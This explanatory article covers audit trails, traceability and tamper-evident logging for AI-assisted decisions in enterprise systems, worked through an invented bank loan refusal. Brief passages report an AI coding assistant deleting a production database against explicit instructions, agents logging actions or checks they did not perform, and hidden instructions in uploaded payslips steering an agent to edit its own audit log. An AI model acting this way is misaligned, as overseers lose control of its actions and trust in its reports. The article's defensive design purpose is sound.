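# Transparency and explainability of AI decisions in enterprise system architecture

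## AI decisions in enterprise systems and what can be asked about them

Transparency and explainability of AI decisions concern whether people can find out how a decision involving an AI model was made. In a company or public body, the model is usually one component among many. Other programs collect its input, and its output goes to more programs and to staff, who act on it. Enterprise system architecture is the arrangement of these parts: which program holds which data, which program calls which, where a fixed rule applies, and where a person must approve an action before it is taken.

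People have wanted such accounts since the 1970s, when lenders began to score consumers' credit by computer. Some programs of that time could provide them easily. MYCIN, a research prototype for diagnosing blood infections, could list the hand-written rules that had led to a diagnosis. Most current models contain no hand-written rules to list, and many decisions now pass through more than one model.

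### A refused loan

A woman applies to a bank for a loan and uploads her payslips and bank statements. An AI agent, a program built around a language model, reads them, looks up her existing debts and fills in a form with her income, her debts and her years in the job. A second model, the scoring model, uses the form to estimate the probability that she will default (fail to repay) as 0.14. The bank has a rule to refuse any application with a probability above 0.10. A loan officer looks over the file and confirms the refusal, and the bank sends her a letter.

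The case is invented but plausible. *MASCA* (2025), a research proposal for several language-model agents that assess credit together, described credit assessment as a field that such agents had barely entered. *MortarBench* (2026), which presents a test for mortgage agents, reports that firms that process loan applications have begun to use agents in their workflows. Much of the work is checking whether the borrower's claims about her assets, debts and accounts agree with her bank statements, and whether the application meets the lending guidelines.

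The bank's system has data stores that hold the customer records and the uploaded documents. Its services are small programs that each do one job on request, such as fetching a list of debts. The scoring model has an endpoint, a network address where other software sends an input and gets back the model's output. The rule with the 0.10 limit is a few lines of ordinary code. Workflow software moves the application from one step to the next and holds it until the officer has clicked. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes an AI model, the program that turns inputs into outputs, from an AI system, which is one or more models together with the other components that make a usable application.

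It is hard to say which step in this system was the bank's decision. The officer clicked last, but he confirmed what the rule had already marked. The rule only compared 0.14, which depended on the income that the agent had copied from the payslips, with 0.10, which somebody had chosen months before the applicant applied. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) sorts the people around a machine learning system by role and uses a loan application as one of its examples. It classes staff who deal with customers as "operators" and more senior employees as "executors", the people who decide, because the senior employees settle the business logic in advance and the person at the desk passes on the result. On that reading the loan officer decided nothing, although the bank's procedure, with its confirm button, is designed as if he did.

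This is harder when several companies are involved. Suppose the bank trained the scoring model itself, rents the language model from a developer, buys data on debts from a credit bureau and runs the whole process in a vendor's workflow software. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this the problem of "many hands". *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) recounts that the most visible cause of a mishap often lies somewhere other than where people made the decisions, and that no single actor is responsible for all of those decisions. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) describes the same structure in hiring software, where data vendors, model developers, platform providers and employers each handle part of the system.

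The organisation at the end of a chain of AI suppliers may not know what it is accountable for. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons. Suppliers withhold what they know, most likely for commercial confidentiality. A supplier may be unaware that it has created a risk. Or the risk may arise only when one firm's component is combined with another's, so nobody could have seen it earlier. System prompts, the standing instructions that software places ahead of a user's text, are an example. Each firm in the chain can add its own, and the others often cannot see them. If a bank's AI agent began to treat one group's documents less favourably, the bank could not tell whether the cause was its own instructions, another firm's, or the combination. *Position is Power* (2025) describes this problem.

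### What the models compute

If the scoring model is a neural network, it consists of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and applies a fixed function to the sum. With inputs of 0.5 and 2 and weights of 2 and −0.3, the sum is 0.4. A common function leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so this unit would output 0.4. This output, called the unit's activation, becomes an input to the next layer.

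Training set the weights of the bank's model, using the records of earlier borrowers. Zednik (2019) explains in *Solving the Black Box Problem* that developers choose the type of model, the learning algorithm and the training data, but typically not the values of the weights. Running the trained model on a new case is called inference. During inference, the weights stay the same for every applicant, while the model computes new activations for each application. These activations are lost afterwards unless someone has arranged to save them.

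A language model does the same kind of arithmetic on text. It takes a passage split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks a token, adds it to the passage and runs the model again. Some models write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

An agent is more than a language model. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word for a system that runs in a loop of planning a step, acting and observing the outcome. The paper uses "planning" to mean only that the output resembles what a person who was planning would produce. The bank's agent might read a payslip, find an employer's name that is missing from the bank statement, and fetch an earlier statement to check. The paper calls the code that runs the loop the harness, and the code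 that gives the model access to tools and memory the scaffold, but *SIA* (2026) treats the two words as synonyms.

When a step calls for a lookup in the bank's database, the model writes a tool call, which is text in an agreed format that names a tool and the details to look up. Ordinary code parses the text, routes the request to the right program and puts the result into the model's next input, so the model never accesses the database directly. "The agent looked up her debts" therefore describes two quite different operations, a computation over weights that led to a request and a database query much like any other.

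### Four words with shifting meanings

People who want an account of the refusal will ask for transparency, traceability, explainability or interpretability, but these words have no agreed definitions in the literature. In *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that is now under revision, transparency can answer "what happened" in a system, explainability "how" it reached a decision, and interpretability "why", including what the decision means to the user. Tomsett and colleagues instead define transparency as the degree to which a system gives information about its internal workings and training data, and explainability as the degree to which it can clarify the cause of its outputs. They define interpretability as how much of that information a person can understand and use, so it also depends on the reader.

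If a bank let outsiders inspect the weights of its scoring model, the system would become more transparent as Tomsett and colleagues define the term. NIST, however, classifies the mechanisms underlying a system's operation under explainability.

Traceability is the ability to follow a decision back to the data, software versions, rules and people behind it. Neither source defines the term. NIST comes closest, saying that transparency extends to how and when people made decisions about a system's deployment and use, and who made them. It also advises keeping track of where training data came from. Transparency is best reserved for the broader question of whether information about a system and its outputs reaches the people concerned. Explainability is the capacity to give an account of an output, and interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand the output or the model. Interpretability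 has a second meaning, as the name of the research field that studies models' weights and activations.

### Four questions about one refusal

Since the words move about, it is safer to put the questions directly.

1. What happened?
2. Under which versions, rules and authority did it happen?
3. Why this output rather than another?
4. What computation inside the model produced it?

For the refused loan, the answer to the first question is a sequence of events. The agent opened certain documents and entered certain figures in the form, the scoring model returned 0.14, the rule marked the application for refusal, and the officer confirmed it. The sequence might also show that the agent entered the applicant's basic pay as her income and left out her overtime. But someone could know all of these events and still not know whether the refusal was proper.

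Suppose the limit was 0.15 until the Monday before, and that she would have got the loan under that limit. The bank's credit committee may have lowered it after a bad quarter, or a developer may have changed it for a test and forgotten to change it back. The events on the day are the same in both cases, but they differ in which version of the rule was in force and who had the authority to put it there. The same applies to the version of each model, the agent's instructions, and whether this officer could overrule a refusal or only sign it.

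Even if the model was approved, the committee voted for the limit and the officer acted within his powers, that does not explain why the score was 0.14. The bank refused because 0.14 is more than 0.10, which answers part of the third question. This explains the rule's output, but explaining the score requires looking at the scoring model and then at the agent that supplied the income figure. The answer also depends on what "rather than another" refers to. One can ask why the bank refused instead of approving, why the score was 0.14 instead of the 0.09 that the same model might have returned with the overtime included, or whether an applicant with the same finances but a different birthplace would have had the same score. Answering one of these questions can leave the others open.

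If someone tries the overtime figure and the score does fall to 0.09, the bank knows how the output depends on one input, but not what the model did in between, because different computations can lead to the same result. Zednik takes an example from research on networks that work out sums with brackets, such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7). One method finishes the inner brackets first and gets −1, then 6, then −1. Another removes the brackets and works from left to right, flipping signs as needed, and gets 3, then 6, then −1. After reading the 3, the network would hold −1 under the first method and 6 under the second, so someone could tell which method it used only by examining its activations.

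Likewise, a full account of the scoring model's arithmetic would not show whether the officer opened the file before he clicked.

Zednik asks four questions about a loan risk model: what it does, why, how, and where in the hardware. These questions apply to a model that takes an input and returns an output. Questions about the whole system must also cover the committees, limits and officers around the model.

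### Who is asking

A system can be clear to one person and opaque to another. Zednik builds on a definition by the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who calls a system opaque to a person at a given time when that person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Zednik takes these to be the elements the person could cite in an explanation, which depend on what the person has to do.

The applicant wants the third question answered. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) sorts users' needs by the questions they ask, and two of its types fit her: why the system did not give a different result, and how to change the case so that it would. A list of software versions would not help her. Her interests also differ from the bank's, because a lender may worry that an applicant who understands the system well could game it, as Tomsett and colleagues point out.

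Before the loan officer signs, he needs an answer to the first question: which documents the agent read and what it took from them. He also needs to know how to interpret a score such as 0.14. Only the engineer who maintains the scoring model regularly needs an answer to the fourth question. Zednik imagines a risk model that has combined many data points into an internal category close to "foolhardy" and has placed in it an applicant who once fell for a Ponzi scheme. A bank employee would see nothing unusual in her file, but an engineer who wants to correct the model would benefit from finding that category.

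*Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) groups regulators, judges and auditors into a single audience, which evaluates either how a system performs or whether a particular output was appropriate and lawful. In the loan case, an auditor who checks whether the bank follows its own procedures starts by asking the second question about thousands of loans, while a court considers one refusal. If the applicant claims discrimination, the judge has to know whether her birthplace made a difference. This is the third question again, but with a different comparison from the one the applicant began with. The judge will want evidence, whereas the applicant might have accepted a helpful letter. Earlier borrowers whose records trained the scoring model may also object to what the bank does with their data, though they may not know that the bank has used it.

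*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) adds that needs also vary with expertise and context, so two applicants may want different explanations. An architect cannot foresee all of these needs, but does control what the system stores, which component calls which, whether a limit is set in a visible rule or inside a model, and what the officer sees before confirming. The architect does not control the weights of a language model that the bank rents. Which of the four questions can the architect answer through the system's design?

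## What an audit trail has to contain

The bank can say what happened to the application, and under which versions, rules and authority, only if its systems stored that information at the time. Enterprise software already logs requests to the scoring model's endpoint, clicks in the workflow software, and changes to the code. Engineers use these logs mainly to find faults, which does not require knowing, for example, which manager approved the model.

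An applicant who disputes a refusal may well need an audit trail. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) defines an audit trail as a chronological, tamper-evident record, meaning one in which a reader can detect later alterations. It links technical events, such as the release of a new model version, with decisions by people, such as the approval of that release. The tools that developers use to train and release models record technical events in detail, including the code and data behind each training run, but they often omit who approved a change, on what conditions and why.

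Static documents such as model cards go out of date. In a model card, a developer briefly describes a model's intended use, test results and known limits. Ojewale and colleagues treat the card as a snapshot because someone usually compiles it by hand for a particular release. If the bank rewrites its agent's instructions in March, a card from January is little help with an application from April.

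The paper's example is similar to the loan case. A hypothetical bank runs a chatbot that answers mortgage questions, while human loan officers decide whether to lend. Months later, a customer complains that he followed the chatbot's guidance but the underwriters then told him the mortgage did not suit his income. To investigate, the bank has to find out which model version was live that day, which instructions and settings applied, which customers had access, and whether anyone had rushed through an emergency fix. In many companies, according to the paper, this information is spread across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads, and is hard to put in order.

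### How events become a trail

Ojewale and colleagues propose an architecture with three layers: capture, store and use.

The capture layer consists of emitters, small pieces of code that developers attach to existing tools to send a structured event whenever something relevant happens. Training software might send one when a training run starts, and release software when a deployment is completed or a configuration changes. People also create events, through a form or a command. An Approval authorises something, such as a dataset or a release. A RiskWaiver permits a departure from a standard control for a limited time or purpose. In an Attestation, someone vouches for a fact, such as the company having a licence for its training data. Each of these events records who made the decision, the reason, the models or deployments concerned, any constraints, and references to supporting documents.

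Suppose the bank's limit fell from 0.15 to 0.10 on the Monday before the refusal. A configuration event would show the change and the account that made it. If the credit committee had voted for the change, an Approval event would carry the committee's name, its reason and a link to the minutes. If an auditor finds the configuration event but no Approval event, the developer's forgotten test becomes the more likely explanation, though the committee may still have agreed by email and never recorded its approval.

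The store layer keeps events in a log that software can add to but not delete from, usually with a hash chain that makes later changes detectable. Companies that will not share their logs can publish signed pointers instead. A language model developer could give the bank a reference to an event in the developer's own trail, along with the model version and a few other harmless fields, and keep the rest private. This would help in supply chains where no firm sees the whole system, if the suppliers take part.

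Auditors work with the use layer, which checks that the sequence of events is intact, filters it by model or deployment to produce a timeline, compares the configurations of two releases, and exports the relevant part as evidence. The system can also log each export as an event, so the trail shows who looked at what.

All events share a core schema with fixed fields: an event identifier, a timestamp, the system, the actor, the event type, identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, a free-form field for details, two hashes and an optional signature. Sectors can add requirements. For example, a profile for high-risk systems might require an Approval before any completed deployment.

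None of these core fields identifies a loan application. An auditor could retrieve every event that concerned the scoring model in the week of the refusal, but could find this applicant's case only if the bank had put her application number into the details. To protect privacy, the paper's demonstration software stores only a hash (a short fingerprint of the data) of each request and response, the response time and, if the operator wants it, a short preview. The bank could use a hash to confirm that a payslip in its archive is the one the agent read, but not to recover a lost payslip.

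The paper acknowledges a more basic limit, which is that a trail gives the order and structure of events but doesn't explain what caused them. In its mortgage example, the bank would still have to analyse its logs and interview staff to learn why the customer got bad advice. In the loan case, the effect of the new limit is easy to work out. But if someone also edited the agent's instructions that Monday and the agent left out the overtime on Thursday, it is harder to tell whether the edit caused the omission, because the agent might have left out the overtime under the old instructions too.

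The software is a proof of concept, and the paper leaves open how auditors and regulators would use such a trail in practice.

### The record of one refusal

To account for its decision on a single application, the bank needs a decision record, which is the stored data about that decision. The table lists the fields the record would contain for the refused loan and which questions about the refusal each one helps to answer.

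| Field | What it holds for this refusal | Question it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Input snapshot | Copies of the payslips and bank statements, and the form exactly as the scoring model received it | What happened? Why this output? |
| Model and prompt versions | The language model that responded, the agent's instructions, the version of the scoring model | Under which versions? |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, top-p and seed for each call to the language model | Under which versions? Why this output? |
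| Retrieved documents | The earlier bank statement that the agent fetched, and the guideline on what counts as income | What happened? Why this output? |
| Tool calls | For the debt lookup, the customer number sent and the debts returned | What happened? |
| Outputs | The score of 0.14, the rule's mark, the letter | What happened? |
| Rule version | The limit of 0.10, the date it took effect, the limit before it | Under which rules? Why a refusal rather than an approval? |
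| Authority | The approval of the limit, the agent's access rights, the officer's power to overrule | Under whose authority? |
| Human review | What the officer saw, opened and changed before he confirmed | What happened? Under whose authority? |

The input snapshot has to be a copy. If the record only points to the customer's file, an investigator who opens it next year will find the customer's debts at that time, not those at the time of the decision. The bank should keep both the payslips and the form, because comparing them shows that the overtime was left out when the agent filled in the form, so the scoring model never received it.

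The bank can easily store versions of software it controls, but this is harder for the language model it rents. If another firm in the chain adds a system prompt that the bank cannot see, the bank can record only its own part of the instructions.

Sampling settings control how the software picks a token from the probabilities that the language model computes. Suppose that, at the income field, the model gives a probability of 0.8 to the token that begins the basic pay and 0.2 to the token that begins the figure with overtime. At a temperature of 1, the software draws at random using these probabilities unchanged, so about one run in five will include the overtime. At any other temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 0.5 changes the probabilities to roughly 0.94 and 0.06. Top-p restricts the draw to the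 most probable tokens, and the seed is a number that starts the random draw. Without a record of these settings, the bank cannot tell whether chance could have affected the income figure.

Retrieved documents can change who is responsible for an error. For example, the agent may have looked up the bank's income guideline and found an old version that excluded overtime. If it then filled in the form as that version required, the error belongs to whoever left the old version in the document store.

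An audit trail has to record both the arguments and the results of each tool call. If a lookup uses a mistyped customer number, it returns an accurate list of another customer's debts, and the list alone would not look wrong.

The record should describe each person's authority on the day of the decision, because people change jobs and their access rights change with them. It should also describe the agent's authority that day, because the agent reads customer data under an account that somebody set up.

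Human review is the field that companies are most likely to reduce to a name and a time. The trade publication TechTarget argues that a logged approval is not enough, because the approver may have worked from a summary, score or shortlist that the software prepared. It says companies should record what the reviewer saw and what they accepted, rejected, edited or passed to someone else. Its main example is hiring, where a recruiter may read a summary of an interview that software conducted but not the transcript.

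For the loan officer, this means storing the contents of his screen, or the version of the page and the data that filled it. A reviewer can then check whether the screen showed the payslips or only the income figure and a red mark next to 0.14. The record should also show which documents he opened, how long he took, and the old and new values of anything he corrected. However, a click on the payslip does not prove that he read it, and the article is an editor's argument, without evidence that companies with such records make better decisions.

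No field in the table records the computation inside the model. If the bank has the exact version of its scoring model and the exact form, its engineers can recompute the activations. Only the developer could do that for the rented language model.

A record like this contains a lot of sensitive material, and Ojewale and colleagues advise companies to minimize personal content and to prefer metadata to raw text. The bank cannot fully follow that advice and still find the missing overtime, but it can keep the documents in a separate store with stricter access and put only references and hashes in the trail.

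### Linking the programs

The fields of the decision record come from several programs, and the bank has to know which entries belong together. Systems usually link them with a trace identifier, because timestamps can't distinguish applications that the endpoint scores in the same second. When an application comes in, the first program generates a long random number and attaches it to every call it makes to another program, and each of those programs passes it on. Every program reports each operation as a span, a small record with a name, a start and end time, the trace identifier, its own identifier and the identifier of the span that called it. The bank can then collect all spans with the same trace identifier and place each under its caller to get a tree of the whole process.

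The trace tree often ends when a person gets involved. If the officer opens the case the next morning, his browser starts a new trace, so the bank also needs the application number on both traces to link them. The committee's approval of the limit is in neither trace, and an investigator can find it only through the rule version.

Programs from different vendors also have to use the same names for the same things. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software, defines names for the details of a call to a language model, including the provider, temperature, top-p, seed and number of tokens. It has separate names for the model requested ("gpt-4" in the document's example) and the model that responded ("gpt-4-0613"). The dated name is the useful one for the bank. Other spans describe document retrieval and tool execution.

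OpenTelemetry advises against capturing instructions, inputs and outputs by default because they are often large and sensitive. Recording the arguments and results of tool calls is also optional, as is recording the list of retrieved documents. With the default settings, a bank's trace would show that the agent called the debt lookup at 10:42, but not for which customer or with what result. For production systems that handle sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content elsewhere and putting a reference on the span. If the bank records the retrieved documents, OpenTelemetry suggests including at least an identifier and a relevance score for each. The bank should also record a version, because a guideline may keep its identifier after someone edits it.

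The conventions are also unfinished. They moved to their own repository in June 2026, and Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that on 21 August they still had the status "Development" and no official release there. Field names have changed, for example from "gen_ai.system" to "gen_ai.provider.name" for the provider in version 1.37, according to a list by the software company Greptime (2026). A bank that keeps loan records for years should therefore store the version of the conventions with them. Wang adds that spans appear only where somebody has instrumented the software. A gateway that handles all language model calls will not record a tool that the agent runs locally.

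A trace shows which program called which, but not necessarily which data came from which or who is responsible for the data. *PROV-O* (2013), a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard that long predates agents built on language models, provides a vocabulary for recording both. Its three basic classes are entities, such as documents or datasets; activities, which happen over a period of time; and agents, which are the people, organisations or software that bear responsibility. Fixed relations connect them. In the standard's example, Derek makes a bar chart of crime statistics for a newspaper. The chart `wasDerivedFrom` a table, the table `wasGeneratedBy` an activity that `used` government data, and Derek `actedOnBehalfOf` the newspaper.

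In the loan example, the score `wasDerivedFrom` the form, the form `wasGeneratedBy` the agent's reading of the documents, and that reading `used` the payslips. The officer `actedOnBehalfOf` the bank. The new limit `wasRevisionOf` the old one, which can include the time it stopped applying. An investigator can follow these links from the refusal letter back to the payslip, even if the programs in between belong to different companies, as long as they all use the vocabulary.

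The relations are only as accurate as what someone enters. The score is recorded as `wasDerivedFrom` the form whether or not the income figure affected it. The bank can also record the officer as the person responsible for the refusal, although Tomsett and colleagues would say that the people who set the limit made the decision.

### What existing formats let an investigator recover

Solozobov (2026), in *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions*, ran a small test of how much an investigator could recover from the traces that common agent software produces. Solozobov, an independent researcher, looked for seven properties of a decision:

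- the inputs
- the policy basis, meaning the rule that applied
- the identity of the operator on whose behalf the agent acted
- the authorisation, meaning what the agent had permission to do
- the model's reasoning
- the action taken
- the state of things afterwards

He used one example trace for each of six formats. Four belong to particular products: AWS Bedrock Agents, LangSmith, Anthropic's tool use for Claude, and OpenAI's Agents software. The fifth is OpenTelemetry's format, as exported by Google's Vertex Agent Engine. The sixth is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to tools and data. His program classified each property as fully recoverable, partly recoverable, missing, or "opaque", meaning it exists but outsiders cannot inspect it. A fully recoverable property counts as 1, a partly recoverable one as 0.5, and the others as 0. Completeness is the total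 divided by seven.

| Format | Missing or partial, apart from the model's reasoning | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Bedrock Agents | Nothing | 85.7% |
| OpenAI Agents | Nothing | 85.7% |
| LangSmith | State afterwards | 71.4% |
| Anthropic tool use | Policy basis | 71.4% |
| OpenTelemetry (Vertex) | Policy basis, authorisation, state afterwards | 42.9% |
| MCP | Policy basis, operator identity; inputs and state afterwards in part | 42.9% |

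The action could be fully recovered from all six formats, but the model's reasoning could not be fully recovered from any of them. The policy basis was complete in three formats and missing from the other three. For the loan, every format would show the refusal, but half would leave out the limit it was based on.

These figures don't support a ranking of the products, and Solozobov does not use them that way. The traces are hand-made examples with placeholder times and contents, included with his program to show that it can read each format. The Bedrock example earned full marks for policy basis because one step names a policy, "refund-policy-v3", and it would have scored zero on that property without that step. With only one example per format, nobody can separate the effect of the format from the effect of how the example was written. Solozobov also devised the list of properties, wrote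 the program and ran the classification alone. He plans a larger study with two annotators and 20 to 50 real traces per format.

The finding about reasoning is even weaker, because the scheme classifies model reasoning as "opaque" for every format from the start. It counts a chain of thought as reasoning, even though some models produce one that their operators can read and store. This test could not determine whether such a text matches the process that produced the output.

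Solozobov usefully warns that a system can produce plenty of trace data and still lack the one item an investigator needs. He calls the opposite assumption the "container fallacy". A company can also use his list of properties as a checklist for its own traces.

Solozobov applied the same scheme to a real incident. In July 2025, the AI coding assistant of Replit, an online platform for writing software, deleted an entire live production database despite explicit instructions not to make such changes. He did not have Replit's logs, so he reconstructed the event from its entry in the incident register of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). His reconstruction has four fragments: the user's prompt, the model's output, the command to delete the database, and the deletion. Their order follows the public record, but the times are placeholders.

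This reconstruction also scored 42.9%. The command and the operator's identity were recoverable, the inputs and the state afterwards were partly recoverable, and the policy basis and authorisation were missing. The public knows that someone had told the assistant not to make such changes, but a model may fail to follow an instruction, so this doesn't show which commands the database's permissions would allow or block. An investigator would want to know which account the assistant used, who had given that account the right to delete a production database, and whether anyone had to approve the command first. Replit may have stored all of this, since the score covers only what outsiders could learn. The loan applicant is also an outsider, who has the letter but depends on the bank's records for everything that led up to it.

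## Whether the audit trail is complete and unaltered

The bank keeps those records itself, and it has an interest in what they show if the applicant complains. An auditor acting for her would want to check three properties: integrity, meaning that nobody has altered the records since the refusal; completeness, meaning that the records cover every event; and occurrence, meaning that the recorded events happened. A log can have one of these properties without the others. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) takes completeness and occurrence from an international auditing standard.

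Zhao illustrates the difference with an invented firm whose agent keeps a signed log of the emails it sends. The log passes every check and lists three emails with attachments to outside addresses. The firm's mail gateway, which all outgoing mail has to go through, shows four from the agent's account. The log alone is not enough to determine whether the agent sent the fourth by a route the log does not cover, the log lost the entry, or a person used the same account.

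### How a hash chain works

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns data of any length into a short string. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. In a hash chain, the hash of each record covers the record itself and the hash before it. Here are three records of the refused loan, with hashes cut to four characters:

| Record | Previous hash | Own hash |
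|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent enters the applicant's income in the form | none | a3f1 |
| 2. The scoring model returns 0.14 | a3f1 | 7c90 |
| 3. The officer confirms the refusal | 7c90 | e25b |

Suppose someone later changes 0.14 to 0.19 to make the refusal look less borderline. An auditor who recomputes the hash of record 2 gets, say, 51d8, where the log has 7c90. If the forger has also replaced that hash, record 3 still contains 7c90 as its previous hash, so the mismatch appears there.

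A hash chain alone cannot reveal a change to the last entry, because no later entry contains its hash. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, edited and deleted single entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events, and the chain alone exposed the change at every position except the last. Removing the last hundred entries also goes undetected. *BioFirewall* (2026) explains that every beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, so a shortened log looks the same as one that was always short. The auditor therefore needs the number of entries and the latest hash from a source outside the log.

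A more serious weakness is that anyone who controls the whole log can change record 2, recompute its hash with the same public function, put the new hash into record 3 and continue to the end. This takes seconds for 100,000 records, and the altered log passes every check.

### Putting part of the proof in other hands

The log software digitally signs each record with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An employee who can write to the log's database but lacks the private key cannot produce valid signatures for records they rewrite. The bank has the key, however, so it can still forge records. Ojewale and colleagues suggest a separate signature for each writer or organisation, which would prevent the bank from forging entries that a vendor signs with its own key.

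Write-once storage prevents data from being overwritten or deleted before a set date. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider it sufficient for internal audit when combined with a hash chain. An outsider still has to trust whoever runs the storage, and *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the same point about any append-only log that the operator controls.

The remedy, called anchoring, is to give an outside party the latest hash. If the bank sends e25b to a timestamping service on the evening of the refusal, it cannot later change any of the three records without producing a final hash that differs from the one it sent. The service learns nothing about the loan. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces linked hashes for timestamping to a 1991 paper by the cryptographers Haber and Stornetta.

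A Merkle tree lets someone check one record against a published hash without seeing the rest. The software hashes each record, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until only one hash, the root, is left. With four records A, B, C and D, the bank can prove that C belongs to the batch by handing over C, the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. The recipient computes the root from these and compares it with the published one. The bank could use this method to prove to the applicant that her record was in that day's batch without disclosing anyone else's. For a batch of a million records, the proof needs only about 20 hashes.

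Anchoring also makes it possible to detect when a bank keeps two versions of its log, each internally valid, and shows one to the applicant and the other to the regulator. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, only the configuration with outside anchoring detected this. They anchored to a public blockchain, which suits parties who have not agreed on whom to trust. They acknowledge that where such an agreement exists, a timestamping service or a public log may be cheaper and simpler. A bank and its regulator can easily reach such an agreement.

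Records that the bank has not yet anchored can still be rewritten. With one event a second and an anchor after every hundred events, up to 100 seconds of records are exposed at a time. An intruder who has taken over the machine can also add false records, which the software will hash and anchor like any others.

Processing time and storage are rarely good reasons to go without these protections. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured a median of 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes per event for their full system, against 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging, mostly on simulated events. At 512 bytes per event, a loan application that produced 50 events would add about 26 kilobytes to the bank's storage, apart from the documents. *AuditWeave* (2026) found hash-chained recording 93 times slower than appending to a plain list, but still fast enough for about 44,600 events a second on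 one processor core. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), all the identity, signature and hash checks for a request took about 174 microseconds on a laptop, while a call to a language model usually takes seconds. The price of anchoring to a blockchain depends much more on the choice of network. For 100,000 events in batches of 100, Bindschaedler and colleagues projected $2.30 on a low-fee network built on top of Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself.

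### What an intact log can leave out

A hash is computed from whatever the software wrote, so it can't show whether the record was accurate in the first place. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the record kept by aider, a coding agent, and then made aider's harness falsify that record as it ran. The harness left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added a sentence the model had never produced in another 14. The hash chain still passed verification in all 28 runs.

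Rejected attempts can accidentally go unrecorded. Suppose the loan agent's first version of the form included the overtime, the form software rejected it because of a misplaced comma, and the second version left the overtime out. If the bank stores only the accepted form, it loses the first attempt, which is the best clue to the error, before anything has hashed it. Dai and colleagues found a similar fault in SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness that they ran unmodified. When the model sent several tool calls at once, the harness rejected the reply and asked for a single call, but recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. It rejected replies for this reason or one other on 19 of 28 runs in one set. The records contained nothing false and appeared complete despite the missing exchanges.

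Careful reading is a poor substitute for an integrity check. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records. The language model that best distinguished the altered copies from the originals flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Three-person panels, deciding by majority, flagged 37% and 10%.

Zhao proves that signatures cannot show that a log is complete if the software that writes it may leave entries out. Suppose an auditor wants to confirm that an officer reviewed every refusal issued by a bank's agent software, which writes its own log. If every logged refusal was reviewed, but the software also issued one that no officer saw and did not log it, the log, its signatures and its anchored hashes would be the same as if that refusal had never happened. An auditor who has only these records, and who must never be wrong, therefore cannot confirm the claim even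 when it is true.

The claim that officers review every refusal is easier to refute than to confirm. One refusal letter with no entry in the officers' review log refutes it, provided that the log is complete. To confirm it, the auditor needs a list of refusal letters from a source other than the agent software, such as the mail system, and has to match every letter with a review.

### Where to capture events

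*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, distinguishes capture code built into the agent's software from interception at its boundaries. Four positions are practical for the bank.

| Position | What it records in the loan case | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Application code, the agent's own program | The guideline the agent retrieved, each draft of the form | Anything the developers forgot to log or switched off |
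| Middleware, shared code that handles every request to a service | Each request to the scoring model and its reply | Steps between requests, and services without the middleware |
| Gateway, a separate program that relays traffic between the agent, the language model and the tools | Every prompt, reply and tool call that goes through it | Tools inside the agent's program, calls by another route, what the officer saw |
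| Operating system | Programs that start, files that change | Why any of this happened |

Application code has the most context, but its record is only as reliable as the program. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) argues for a gateway because agents in a large organisation differ, and some may be misconfigured or compromised. Code inside the agent may also log an intended action as if it had happened. *ExecWeave* (2026) notes that an application's trace does not independently show that an effect occurred, while a monitor in the operating system records the effect but may not be able to link it to a request. The bank therefore needs to record events in at least two places and include the application number in both records.

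Capture in the operating system also produces far more events than a loan agent's own log does, and logging systems can lose records under that load. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) tested several such systems under heavy load. The existing ones lost between 31% and 98% of their records even without an attacker, while the system the paper proposes lost almost none.

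Sequence numbers help auditors detect some missing log entries. In *HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating failures of AI agents, each capture point numbers its entries. If the gateway recorded two attempts to submit the form as entries 1 and 2, but the log contains only entry 2, the auditor knows that the first entry is missing. This works only for traffic that reaches the gateway.

### Why the agent should not write its own record

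The loan agent reads documents that strangers upload. A payslip could contain hidden instructions for the language model, and if the agent can write to the audit trail, those instructions might cause the agent to add or remove an entry. Even without an attack, an agent might write that it checked the applicant's income when it did not. The agent's account of what it did is still worth keeping, as long as the log labels it as the agent's.

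Records of approvals need the same care. In another of Zhao's examples, the agent's chat interface logs that a user confirmed an email, but the firm's authorization server, which issues permissions, has no matching approval. The chat log entry shows only that the interface registered a confirmation under the user's account. The record of the loan officer's confirmation should therefore come from the workflow software where he signs in, and the agent should have no access to that record.

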